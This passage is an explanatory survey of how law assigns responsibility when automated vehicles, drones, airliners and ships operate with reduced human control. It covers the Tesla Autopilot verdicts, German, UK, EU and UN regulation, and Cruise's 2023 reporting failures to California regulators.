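Zhai and colleagues found that participants held humans less responsible at higher levels of driving automation, partly because they thought humans had less control. In another study, participants still gave some responsibility to passengers in fully automated cars because they thought the passengers should have foreseen possible harm. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reviews both findings and reports a survey of people who might one day ride in autonomous ambulances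 for work.

They questioned 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, in a survey published in November 2026. The respondents were to imagine an ambulance that drives itself, with a crew who need not touch the wheel or pedals. They then chose who would be most responsible for a crash, and how much of the responsibility that party should bear:

| Most responsible party | Normal driving | Emergency driving |
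|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

The respondents trusted the ambulance less in an emergency and were less willing to ride in it, but 30 of the 34 named the same party in both conditions. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it an average of about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

The respondents put most of the blame on colleagues in their own position, who might be treating a patient when the crash happened. Professional duty may explain this, or some respondents may have assumed that the crew would still have to supervise the driving, which the questionnaire did not rule out. The question about normal driving always came first, which may have encouraged people to repeat their answer. All 34 respondents came from a single station, so the percentages are weak evidence about firefighters elsewhere.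 One respondent would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while it was on.

### From prosecuting drivers to suing Tesla

In early criminal cases over Autopilot, as in Tempe, prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged its driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, but not Tesla, in what Newsday describes as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023.

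Tesla won the first two American jury trials over Autopilot crashes, both in California in 2023. It first lost one in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which was tried in Miami.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly injured.

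McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. Tesla argued that this made him the sole cause and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. Many override rules assume that a driver who presses the accelerator has chosen to overrule the software. But McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's advertising had encouraged that belief, and that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, although it could have blocked the system there.

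The jury found that the car had a design defect, that Tesla had failed to warn of the danger, and that both had contributed to the harm. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The damages were as follows:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for all the harm | About $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent share | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
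| Total that Tesla must pay | About $243 million |

As in the experiments, the driver bore the larger share of the blame. But the jurors, who had heard weeks of evidence about the design, assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. They also used punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, to make the company pay far more than its share of the harm.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal (2026), *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. In a filing reported on 9 November, the company again blames McGee's recklessness (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo maintain that the jury had enough evidence to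 find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

The attorneys general of the three states ask the court to reverse the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit's effect depends on which compensation the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Three times the compensation for all the harm is about $387 million, more than the punitive damages awarded, so the award would stand.

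### Fault, defects and insurance

The law of fault makes people pay for harm caused by their own carelessness. That is a reasonable rule for a driver who was looking for a phone, but the victim may not get the money. McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, was assigned 67 per cent of the compensation. His share came to about $86 million, far more than most drivers or their insurers could pay. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla does not have to cover what a driver cannot. The jury's division of fault can therefore determine how much a victim receives.

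A manufacturer's product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In many cases the victim need not show that anyone at the company was careless. But proving a defect in driving software takes experts, money and access to data that the manufacturer usually holds. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

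Who pays first depends on insurance. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car is liable for most injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims get compensation much sooner this way than through a lawsuit lasting years. But if the insurer finds a defect too expensive to prove, car owners bear the cost through their premiums, and the manufacturer has less reason to improve its software.

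### Making the manufacturer answer

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, proposed in 2023 that the law treat driving software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. The manufacturer would be liable for the software's negligence, because software cannot pay damages. A victim would need to show only that the car had driven worse than a careful person would have, without having to find the fault in its code.

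Negligence would have been fairly simple to judge in Tempe. A careful driver on a lit, dry road would have slowed down for a woman crossing ahead, so the computer driver was negligent, regardless of why its classification of her kept changing. Vasquez could still have been negligent as well. Key Largo is harder because the software was steering while McGee pressed the accelerator, and the parties would have argued about which driver was in charge. Mukherjee and colleagues note that Widen and Koopman call such arrangements the "awkward middle". In these cases, Widen and Koopman would excuse a human driver who had no fair chance to take over.

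Two other legal scholars, Rachum-Twaig and Perl, would give the person in the car a separate legal role of "supervisor". The supervisor's liability would depend on whether the system had given adequate alerts and information about the road and its own condition. Supervisors would be less liable if the manufacturer had left them poorly equipped to supervise, but not if they had ignored good alerts.

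Opponents say that heavier liability would delay technology that saves lives. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has asked the appeals court to vacate the *Benavides* verdict. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the Chamber objects to a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry, and to the size of the punitive damages. Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, reports an association of plaintiffs' lawyers' response that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products. Both groups have a financial interest in the dispute.

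The economic argument for the objection is that a manufacturer pays for the crashes its software causes but receives nothing for those it prevents. Suppose human drivers in a fleet cause 100 crashes a year at $1 million each, and software would cause 50. Society would save $50 million a year, but the manufacturer's annual liability would rise from nothing to $50 million. It might then decide not to sell the software.

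That result depends on how much the manufacturer can charge. The owners of these cars would no longer need insurance against $100 million of crashes, so they could pay the manufacturer an extra $50 million and still be $50 million better off. Full liability for actual harm therefore need not keep safer software off the market, but it can if insurers are slow to lower their premiums or if courts make companies pay much more than drivers for the same injury. Courts do this through punitive damages, which in *Benavides* were almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

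The objection also assumes that the software is safer. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled automated cars on American roads. They found that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones. That supports caution about liability for vehicles that have been shown to be safer than human drivers. The case for caution is much weaker for driver assistance such as Autopilot, for which independent studies have found little or no benefit beyond that of automatic emergency braking.

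### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it disputed whether software on its own was a product.

The new directive states that it is. A manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from its updates, its failure to supply a safety update, or a system's continued learning. This directly addresses the problem of Matthias's lift in law, because a manufacturer can no longer escape liability merely by showing that the machine changed its own behaviour after leaving the factory.

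Victims will also find it easier to prove their case. Once they have presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true and the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to disprove what the court presumes.

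Under the directive, unlike in Florida, a bystander in Benavides Leon's position could claim full compensation from the manufacturer even if someone else, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the driver. A driver hurt in his own car could still receive less, or nothing, if he was careless. The directive provides only for compensation, so European manufacturers do not face punitive awards under it like the one against Tesla.

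Manufacturers keep one defence that leaves part of Matthias's gap open. They are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. For a car that receives updates, that control can last for years after the sale, and every reported crash adds to what the manufacturer could have known. The directive lets member states remove the defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg had already done so under the old rules.

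## Laws that put an organisation in the driver's, pilot's or master's place, 2021 to 2026

While product liability law decides who pays after a machine has hurt someone, traffic, aviation and shipping law impose duties whether or not anyone is hurt, mostly on a person at the controls. A driver must obey traffic lights and stop after a crash. A pilot in command must check that the aircraft is fit to fly, and a ship's master must keep a lookout and help people in distress at sea. When software is in control, there may be nobody aboard to perform these duties, so the vehicle may be illegal even if it operates safely.

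Vehicle approval law had the same problem. The German government explained in its 2021 bill on driverless vehicles that EU approval rules always assumed a human driver.

The 1968 Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Its member countries added Article 34 bis, which took effect on 14 July 2022 and treats this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national legislation on its operation. The exemption applies only within the country whose legislation the system meets, so a driverless bus that is legal in Germany has no right under the article to continue into France. Each country decides who takes over the driver's duties.

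### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act took effect on 28 July 2021, a year before Article 34 bis. It allows level 4 vehicles in defined operating areas and divides the driver's duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's registered keeper (usually an operating company) and a technical supervisor. The supervisor may work remotely but must be a human being, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). *German regulatory framework and provisions* (2024) records that the government designed the law to fit the Vienna Convention as it then stood.

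The supervisor does not drive or watch constantly. Suppose a driverless shuttle finds a delivery van blocking its lane and could pass only by crossing a solid line:

1. The shuttle may not break traffic law on its own decision, so it enters a minimal risk condition. It stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, who may approve it.
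3. The shuttle plans and steers the manoeuvre itself. Rödl's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren* describes the supervisor's powers as limited to approving or prescribing manoeuvres and deactivating the vehicle.
4. If the manoeuvre would endanger other people, the shuttle must not carry it out. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, list this safeguard among the technical requirements.

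The supervisor can therefore always stop the shuttle but cannot force it to make a move that its software classifies as dangerous. Railway engineers divided authority in much the same way when they allowed machines only to stop a train.

The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking and certify that it meets the technical requirements. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and store data on its position, its software, the manoeuvres the supervisor approved and the delay on the radio link. Federal and state authorities may collect this data to check that the vehicle is operating safely. The implementing ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, requires an operating permit for the vehicle, approval of the operating area and registration. A state authority can therefore refuse to approve particular roads even if the federal authority has permitted the vehicle.

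Under German law, a vehicle's keeper is liable without fault and a driver is liable for carelessness, as the law firm Ashurst explains. If there is no driver, the second claim is unavailable. The Bundestag's research service (2026) describes the technical supervisor as a new party who can be held liable. The keeper must buy insurance that covers the supervisor. The keeper's liability without fault for deaths and injuries in one accident is capped at €10 million, twice the ordinary limit.

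Few private owners could meet these obligations. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, conclude that the lawmakers mainly had commercial keepers in mind. Kriebitz and colleagues call the law a "proof of concept", partly because it depends on a stable mobile connection, which rules out many remote areas. They also criticise its rules for unavoidable crashes, under which the software must put human life first and must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The law does not settle whether having broken a traffic rule is such a characteristic.

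Bitkom, the German technology industry association, asks in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that a company, as well as a person, be allowed to act as technical supervisor. It also wants operators to be able to add neighbouring streets without what amounts to a new approval each time. Allowing a company to supervise would suit a control room where staff work in shifts, and would make it harder to put all the blame on whoever was on duty. But it would also remove the only human being the law names. A rule could avoid this by making the company answerable while still requiring a qualified person on every shift.

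### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an organisation responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives. Before a vehicle may drive itself, a public authority must find that it can do so safely and legally. The authority then names an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which must keep the vehicle up to that standard while the authorisation lasts. The entity must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to do the job. The government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

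Some authorised vehicles will need a person who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge and protects them from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the software is engaged. If the vehicle runs a red light during that time, the user-in-charge commits no offence. They remain responsible for insurance, the vehicle's condition and making sure that children wear seat belts.

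The protection ends if the user-in-charge does not take over within the time allowed after the vehicle asks them to. The request must be noticeable and leave enough time to respond, and the vehicle must be able to deal safely with a failure to respond. This comes close to writing into law Flemisch and colleagues' rule that a driver without authority over the vehicle is not responsible for it. Deciding how much time is enough will be difficult because drivers' takeover times vary so widely.

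A vehicle with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, an organisation that oversees its journeys and deals with breakdowns and obstructions. One company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the authorities can fine the self-driving entity, order it to correct the problem or compensate those affected, or suspend the authorisation.

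| Duty | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the driving software safe | Manufacturer, with maintenance by the keeper | Authorised self-driving entity |
| Overseeing a vehicle with nobody at the wheel | Technical supervisor, for whom the keeper is responsible | Licensed operator |
| Answering when the software breaks a traffic rule | Whoever breached their own duty under the law | Authorised self-driving entity, to the regulator |
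| Paying the victim first | Keeper's insurer | Vehicle's insurer |

The UK law also makes it a crime for the entity or operator to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold relevant information. The maximum sentence for an individual is two years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured. Boeing, by contrast, had no duty to tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow response to MCAS. The UK offence is aimed at that kind of omission, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the information was relevant and that somebody withheld it.

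Most of this system does not yet operate, so no court has tested the protection for users-in-charge. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the government still had to develop the detailed legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. The government brought forward one part, permits for small commercial passenger services, with a target of spring 2026.

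### The UN regulations and the safety case

The UN regulations of June 2026 deal with the organisation that builds the automated driving system. Both versions, Regulation No. 185 for type approval and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports on how the system performs on the road, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

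The safety management system is the set of procedures a manufacturer uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and learn from failures, from the first design until the last vehicle leaves service. Internal and external auditors examine it. An audit of Uber before the Tempe crash could have found that the company had no safety division, without examining the code.

Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that its shuttle, driving at up to 40 km/h in dry daylight, poses no unreasonable risk to people who cross away from a crosswalk. If the software needs half a second to respond and the shuttle brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

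$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 11.1\times 0.5 + \frac{11.1^2}{2\times 6} \approx 16 \text{ metres}$$

The manufacturer must therefore show that the sensors recognise a person well beyond 16 metres, including someone pushing a bicycle, that the software predicts the person's path, and that the brakes achieve the assumed force. Some people will step out less than 16 metres ahead, so it must also estimate how often that happens and argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. An assessor can challenge any of these steps. Uber's case would have failed early, because its software was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

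The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads together, because road testing alone would take too long. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. For a rate of $r$ deaths per mile, the distance is

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

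A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years, and a major software change during that time would weaken the result. Simulation is much faster, but it covers only situations that its programmers included or generated. The regulations therefore require the manufacturer to show that its simulator predicts what happens on real roads.

Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious events to the authorities. Each vehicle must record safety-related data that investigators can retrieve in a standard format. If a car crashes during approval tests, guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for a root-cause analysis. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the causes.

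Such an analysis may be hard to do on newer designs, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. In October 2026 Japan proposed work on possible special requirements for these systems, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause. A manufacturer can still test the model's behaviour, but it has much less basis for arguing that the results apply to situations it has not tested.

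### What an authority can refuse

Under Regulation 185, the authority can refuse approval if the audit finds the manufacturer's safety management inadequate, if the safety case does not convince it, or if its own tests contradict the manufacturer's evidence. It can refuse without finding a broken component or waiting for a crash, and it can ask for more evidence first.

But the regulation leaves much to the authority's judgment. It sets no numerical measure for the standard of a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's lobby, objected that nobody can yet measure the same standard in the January draft of the global regulation. It also argued that the draft set no deadline for a decision, provided no appeal, and required assessing safety cases in more depth than any country's authorities had the expertise for. The lobby has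 an interest in lighter rules, but its last objection is serious, because the American aviation regulator had too few specialists who understood MCAS, and a driving system is far more complicated.

AAMVA (2026), the association of American state motor vehicle administrators, drew the opposite conclusion from the same draft and asked for approval before deployment, independent review of the safety case and published summaries. Outside review would help an authority that lacks specialists. The industry lobby would accept reviewers inside the manufacturer if they were organisationally separate, but Boeing's delegates were also separate in this way, and many of them reported undue pressure.

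A country that did not grant the approval has fewer powers. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive approved vehicles would also have certain powers in paragraph 17 of the draft. The UK's representative answered that only the authority granting the approval would have them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Receiving countries can still decide whether and where driverless vehicles may operate. Approval under the regulation gives no automatic right to use public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

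Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. The global regulation binds nobody directly, but countries that joined the 1998 agreement are expected to start their own procedures for adopting all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly" would not copy the text into its own rules.

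Negotiators are discussing changes, including when the software may keep control against the wishes of the person aboard. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that some systems begin a handover only if they can establish that the person is available to drive. If the person then drove unsafely during the handover, the software could take back full control. The software might therefore keep control even if a passenger wakes up and demands to drive. The consistency rule supports that result, provided the software judges the passenger's condition better than the passenger does.

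### Drones without a certificated pilot

In the United States, most commercial drones fly under rules that require a certificated remote pilot, who is directly responsible for the flight and must normally keep the drone in sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for drones that fly out of sight, for example to deliver parcels or inspect pipelines. It sent the final rule to the White House for review in July 2026. The provisions described here come from the proposal.

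The FAA proposed to give the company operating the drones a permit or certificate, instead of certifying a pilot. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators to oversee the drones in the air. The government would vet these people for security, but the company would train them and decide whether they were competent.

The manufacturer would test the drone against industry standards that the FAA had accepted and declare that it complied. This is much closer to self-certification than to the traditional approval of an aircraft design. The FAA's reason is scale, since most of these drones are small, models change quickly, and one coordinator may have to oversee many aircraft. Assigning a pilot to each parcel would also remove most of the economic benefit.

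The proposal also excluded manual control, so a coordinator could tell a drone to turn back, hold or land, but could not steer it. Companies and public agencies that use drones objected that a skilled person may need to take over near a bridge or during a rescue. A good argument for the FAA's position is the distance a drone travels before a correction takes effect. If the radio link and the person's reaction together take one second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time. The argument is weaker for a drone hovering beside a bridge, where the operator has time to react and may handle the task better than the software.

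Pilots of small aeroplanes had a different complaint. The FAA proposed that, in much of the airspace, drones give way only to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. Pilots without such equipment would have a duty to avoid small drones but would be unable to perform it, because the drones are very hard to see.

Removing the certificated pilot also weakens a check inside the company. A pilot in command has final authority and a personal licence to protect, which makes it easier to refuse when a manager wants to fly in bad weather. A flight coordinator whose qualification comes from the employer is in a weaker position to refuse. No one on board is at risk, but people on the ground and in other aircraft still depend on someone being willing to cancel the flight.

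### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Regulators have been much more cautious about removing pilots from airliners. EASA, the European regulator, studied a plan in which two pilots would be aboard, but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. The study, published in 2025, found that nobody could adequately show that this would be as safe, with present cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included fatigue, a pilot falling ill, the loss of one pilot's check on the other, and the time a pilot needs to become fully alert after sleeping. EASA turned its attention to better cockpit technology instead of preparing rules for the plan.

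The risk of illness shows how reliable the technology would have to be. Aviation doctors in many countries use a "1 per cent rule", under which an airline pilot is unfit to fly if the estimated risk of sudden incapacitation exceeds 1 per cent a year. At that limit, the risk per hour is

$$\frac{0.01}{8{,}760} \approx 1.1\times 10^{-6}$$

When a pilot flying alone falls ill, whatever takes over must fail in no more than about one case in 1,100 to stay within the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Most pilots are healthier than this calculation assumes, which relaxes the requirement, but pilots can also fall asleep, which is far more common than a heart attack. Air France flight 447 crashed only four minutes and 23 seconds after its probes iced over.

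Pilot unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the American Air Line Pilots Association, oppose any reduction in the number of pilots. They argue that the second pilot catches errors, shares the work in an emergency and guards against a colleague who means harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing 150 people. However, the unions also have an interest in protecting jobs, and a second pilot does not always prevent a crash, since flight 447 had two at the controls. EASA's finding does not depend on the unions' arguments. EASA puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the pilot, whereas the FAA would accept a manufacturer's declaration under its drone proposal.

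### A ship's master ashore

The law of the sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers. The collision regulations require a lookout by sight and hearing at all times. The Safety of Life at Sea convention requires masters to help people in distress and forbids owners to stop a master from taking a decision the master considers necessary for safety. These rules assume that the master is aboard, though they mostly do not state it.

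The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has written a voluntary code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. The IMO scheduled the code for adoption in May 2026, to be followed by a period of practical experience, and plans a mandatory code that would take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, a country can use the voluntary code to decide what to allow on ships under its flag, but other countries need not treat it as binding.

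The code still requires every ship to have a human master, whatever its degree of automation. The master may work from shore if the technology allows it, but must have the means to intervene when necessary. IMO negotiators also agreed that several masters could be responsible during one voyage, though only one at a time, so responsibility could pass from one shift to the next in a remote control centre.

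Moving the master ashore preserves the legal role more easily than the master's actual authority. A master aboard can order the engines stopped even if the owner objects, but a master ashore sits in the company's building and depends on its screens and data link. If the link fails, the ship must reach a safe state by itself, and the master remains responsible for a vessel they cannot see or command. A ship with no crew also cannot easily lift people out of the water, although it can report their position and stay nearby.

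The code does not solve the older problem of liability for collisions at sea. Under a 1910 convention, each ship is generally liable in proportion to its fault, and if the collision is accidental or its cause remains in doubt, those who suffered the damage bear the loss. A shipowner is liable for the carelessness of the crew. But if carefully tested and maintained software steers one ship into another, there may be no fault for the victim to prove.

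### Duties that contracts can and cannot move

A driverless bus service could involve a vehicle manufacturer, a software developer, an operating company and a contractor that supervises the buses. These companies can agree by contract who will reimburse whom after a crash, but the contract does not release any of them from their duties under public law. For example, if a British regulator suspends a self-driving entity's authorisation, the entity cannot transfer the suspension to a supplier.

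Naming an organisation as responsible therefore closes much of the accountability gap when that organisation can also prevent the harm. The UK's self-driving entity comes closest to combining that responsibility and power. It must be able to keep the vehicle safe, it answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and its managers can be prosecuted for hiding a danger.

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, such as a town's bus company, must pay a victim even if the harm was caused by a software error that the keeper could neither see nor correct. Whether the company recovers the money can depend on its contract with the developer, and a large developer can often limit what it will reimburse a small operator. Regulators could reduce this problem by forbidding such limits for defects in the driving software.

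It can also become harder to tell who has the duty to prevent harm as more companies share the work. In October 2026 the UK proposed that negotiators consider approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would spare manufacturers repeated assessments. In the same document, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK warned that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised a similar question about independent reviewers. The draft regulation did not settle whether a reviewer who accepts a safety case shares responsibility if a dangerous defect then appears.

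The employees who supervise these vehicles, such as technical supervisors, flight coordinators and remote masters, may still be blamed for an accident, as Rafaela Vasquez was in Tempe. UK law gives the person in the driving seat detailed protection, while Germany relies mainly on insurance to protect its supervisors. Insurance pays damages, but a supervisor who missed an alarm on a shift that the company had understaffed could still be prosecuted.

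## Driverless taxis, police and city governments, 2023 to 2026

Laws that hold a company responsible for its vehicles work only if the authorities can find out what the vehicles did. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise had video of this, but the state officials who could suspend its permit left their first briefing without knowing about the dragging.

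### What Cruise knew and what officials learned

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red light at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman and stopped. Cruise later said the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. The software also failed to detect that she was under the car, so it pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Engineers had designed this manoeuvre to make crash scenes safer, but it put the injured woman in more danger by dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

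The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of what followed, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They planned to let a 45-second video "speak for itself" and to answer questions, but not to describe the dragging themselves.

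| Public body | What it learned from Cruise on 3 October | Its power over Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (federal) | A spoken summary and a written report without the dragging, and later a copy of the full video | Recalls and fines |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video, perhaps incomplete, and no mention of the dragging | Could suspend the permit to drive |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | Could suspend the permit to carry passengers |
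| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times, with answers to questions | None over either permit |

The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees recalled playing all of it, though with a poor internet connection. The lawyers thought the dispute hardly mattered, because nobody from Cruise had told the department about the dragging. Two people told the lawyers that an employee at the meeting had been relieved when the officials did not ask about it. That afternoon the city's officials, who could not take the cars off the road, saw the video without interruptions, noticed that the car moved again and asked whether the woman was under it.

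On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the department a version with six camera views, which left out the low front cameras that showed the dragging best. The officials insisted on the original video, and Cruise uploaded it the same day. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars might not respond safely to pedestrians and that Cruise's omission had kept the department from judging that risk in time. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

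According to a filing by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), its analyst declared that Cruise had neither mentioned the dragging nor offered her a video. The Cruise employee who called her said that he had offered one, and internal messages from before the dispute support his account. Even so, the commission did not receive the video until 19 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors, and no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors.

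Ten months later Cruise admitted to a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) explains that the report NHTSA received on 3 October had to describe events after the crash but omitted the dragging. Cruise did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash. The admission is better evidence of intent than the company's own inquiry, though companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial. However, Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from everyone.

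### Small fines and a lost permit

The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000 (IoT World Today, *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*). NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), and the criminal case added $500,000, bringing the three penalties to about $2.1 million. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million and that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

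Losing permission to operate did Cruise far more damage. It stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding of the taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause. Still, the suspension had kept Cruise from earning fares in San Francisco while its main rival, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, continued to operate.

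### Two state agencies and a city without a veto

In California, the DMV decides whether a driverless car is safe enough to use public roads, and the utilities commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it. Either agency can stop a driverless taxi service. NBC Bay Area reported that the commission kept Cruise's passenger permit suspended when it penalized the company.

Under the rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (2026), a company does not need a city's consent to operate driverless cars there, but it must notify the local authorities in writing before it starts. It must list the roads, hours and conditions in which its cars will drive and name a contact person. A city can object before the utilities commission, as San Francisco did in August 2023, but the commission still voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city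 at all hours. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

San Francisco argues for local power on the grounds that the city deals with the consequences. Its firefighters must get round stalled driverless cars, its police redirect traffic and its buses wait behind the stalled cars. By the time of the vote, the fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work that year. City officials also know about street closures, parades and fires before a state agency does. The Cruise case strengthens the city's argument, because on 3 October city officials understood the crash better than the officials who controlled the permits.

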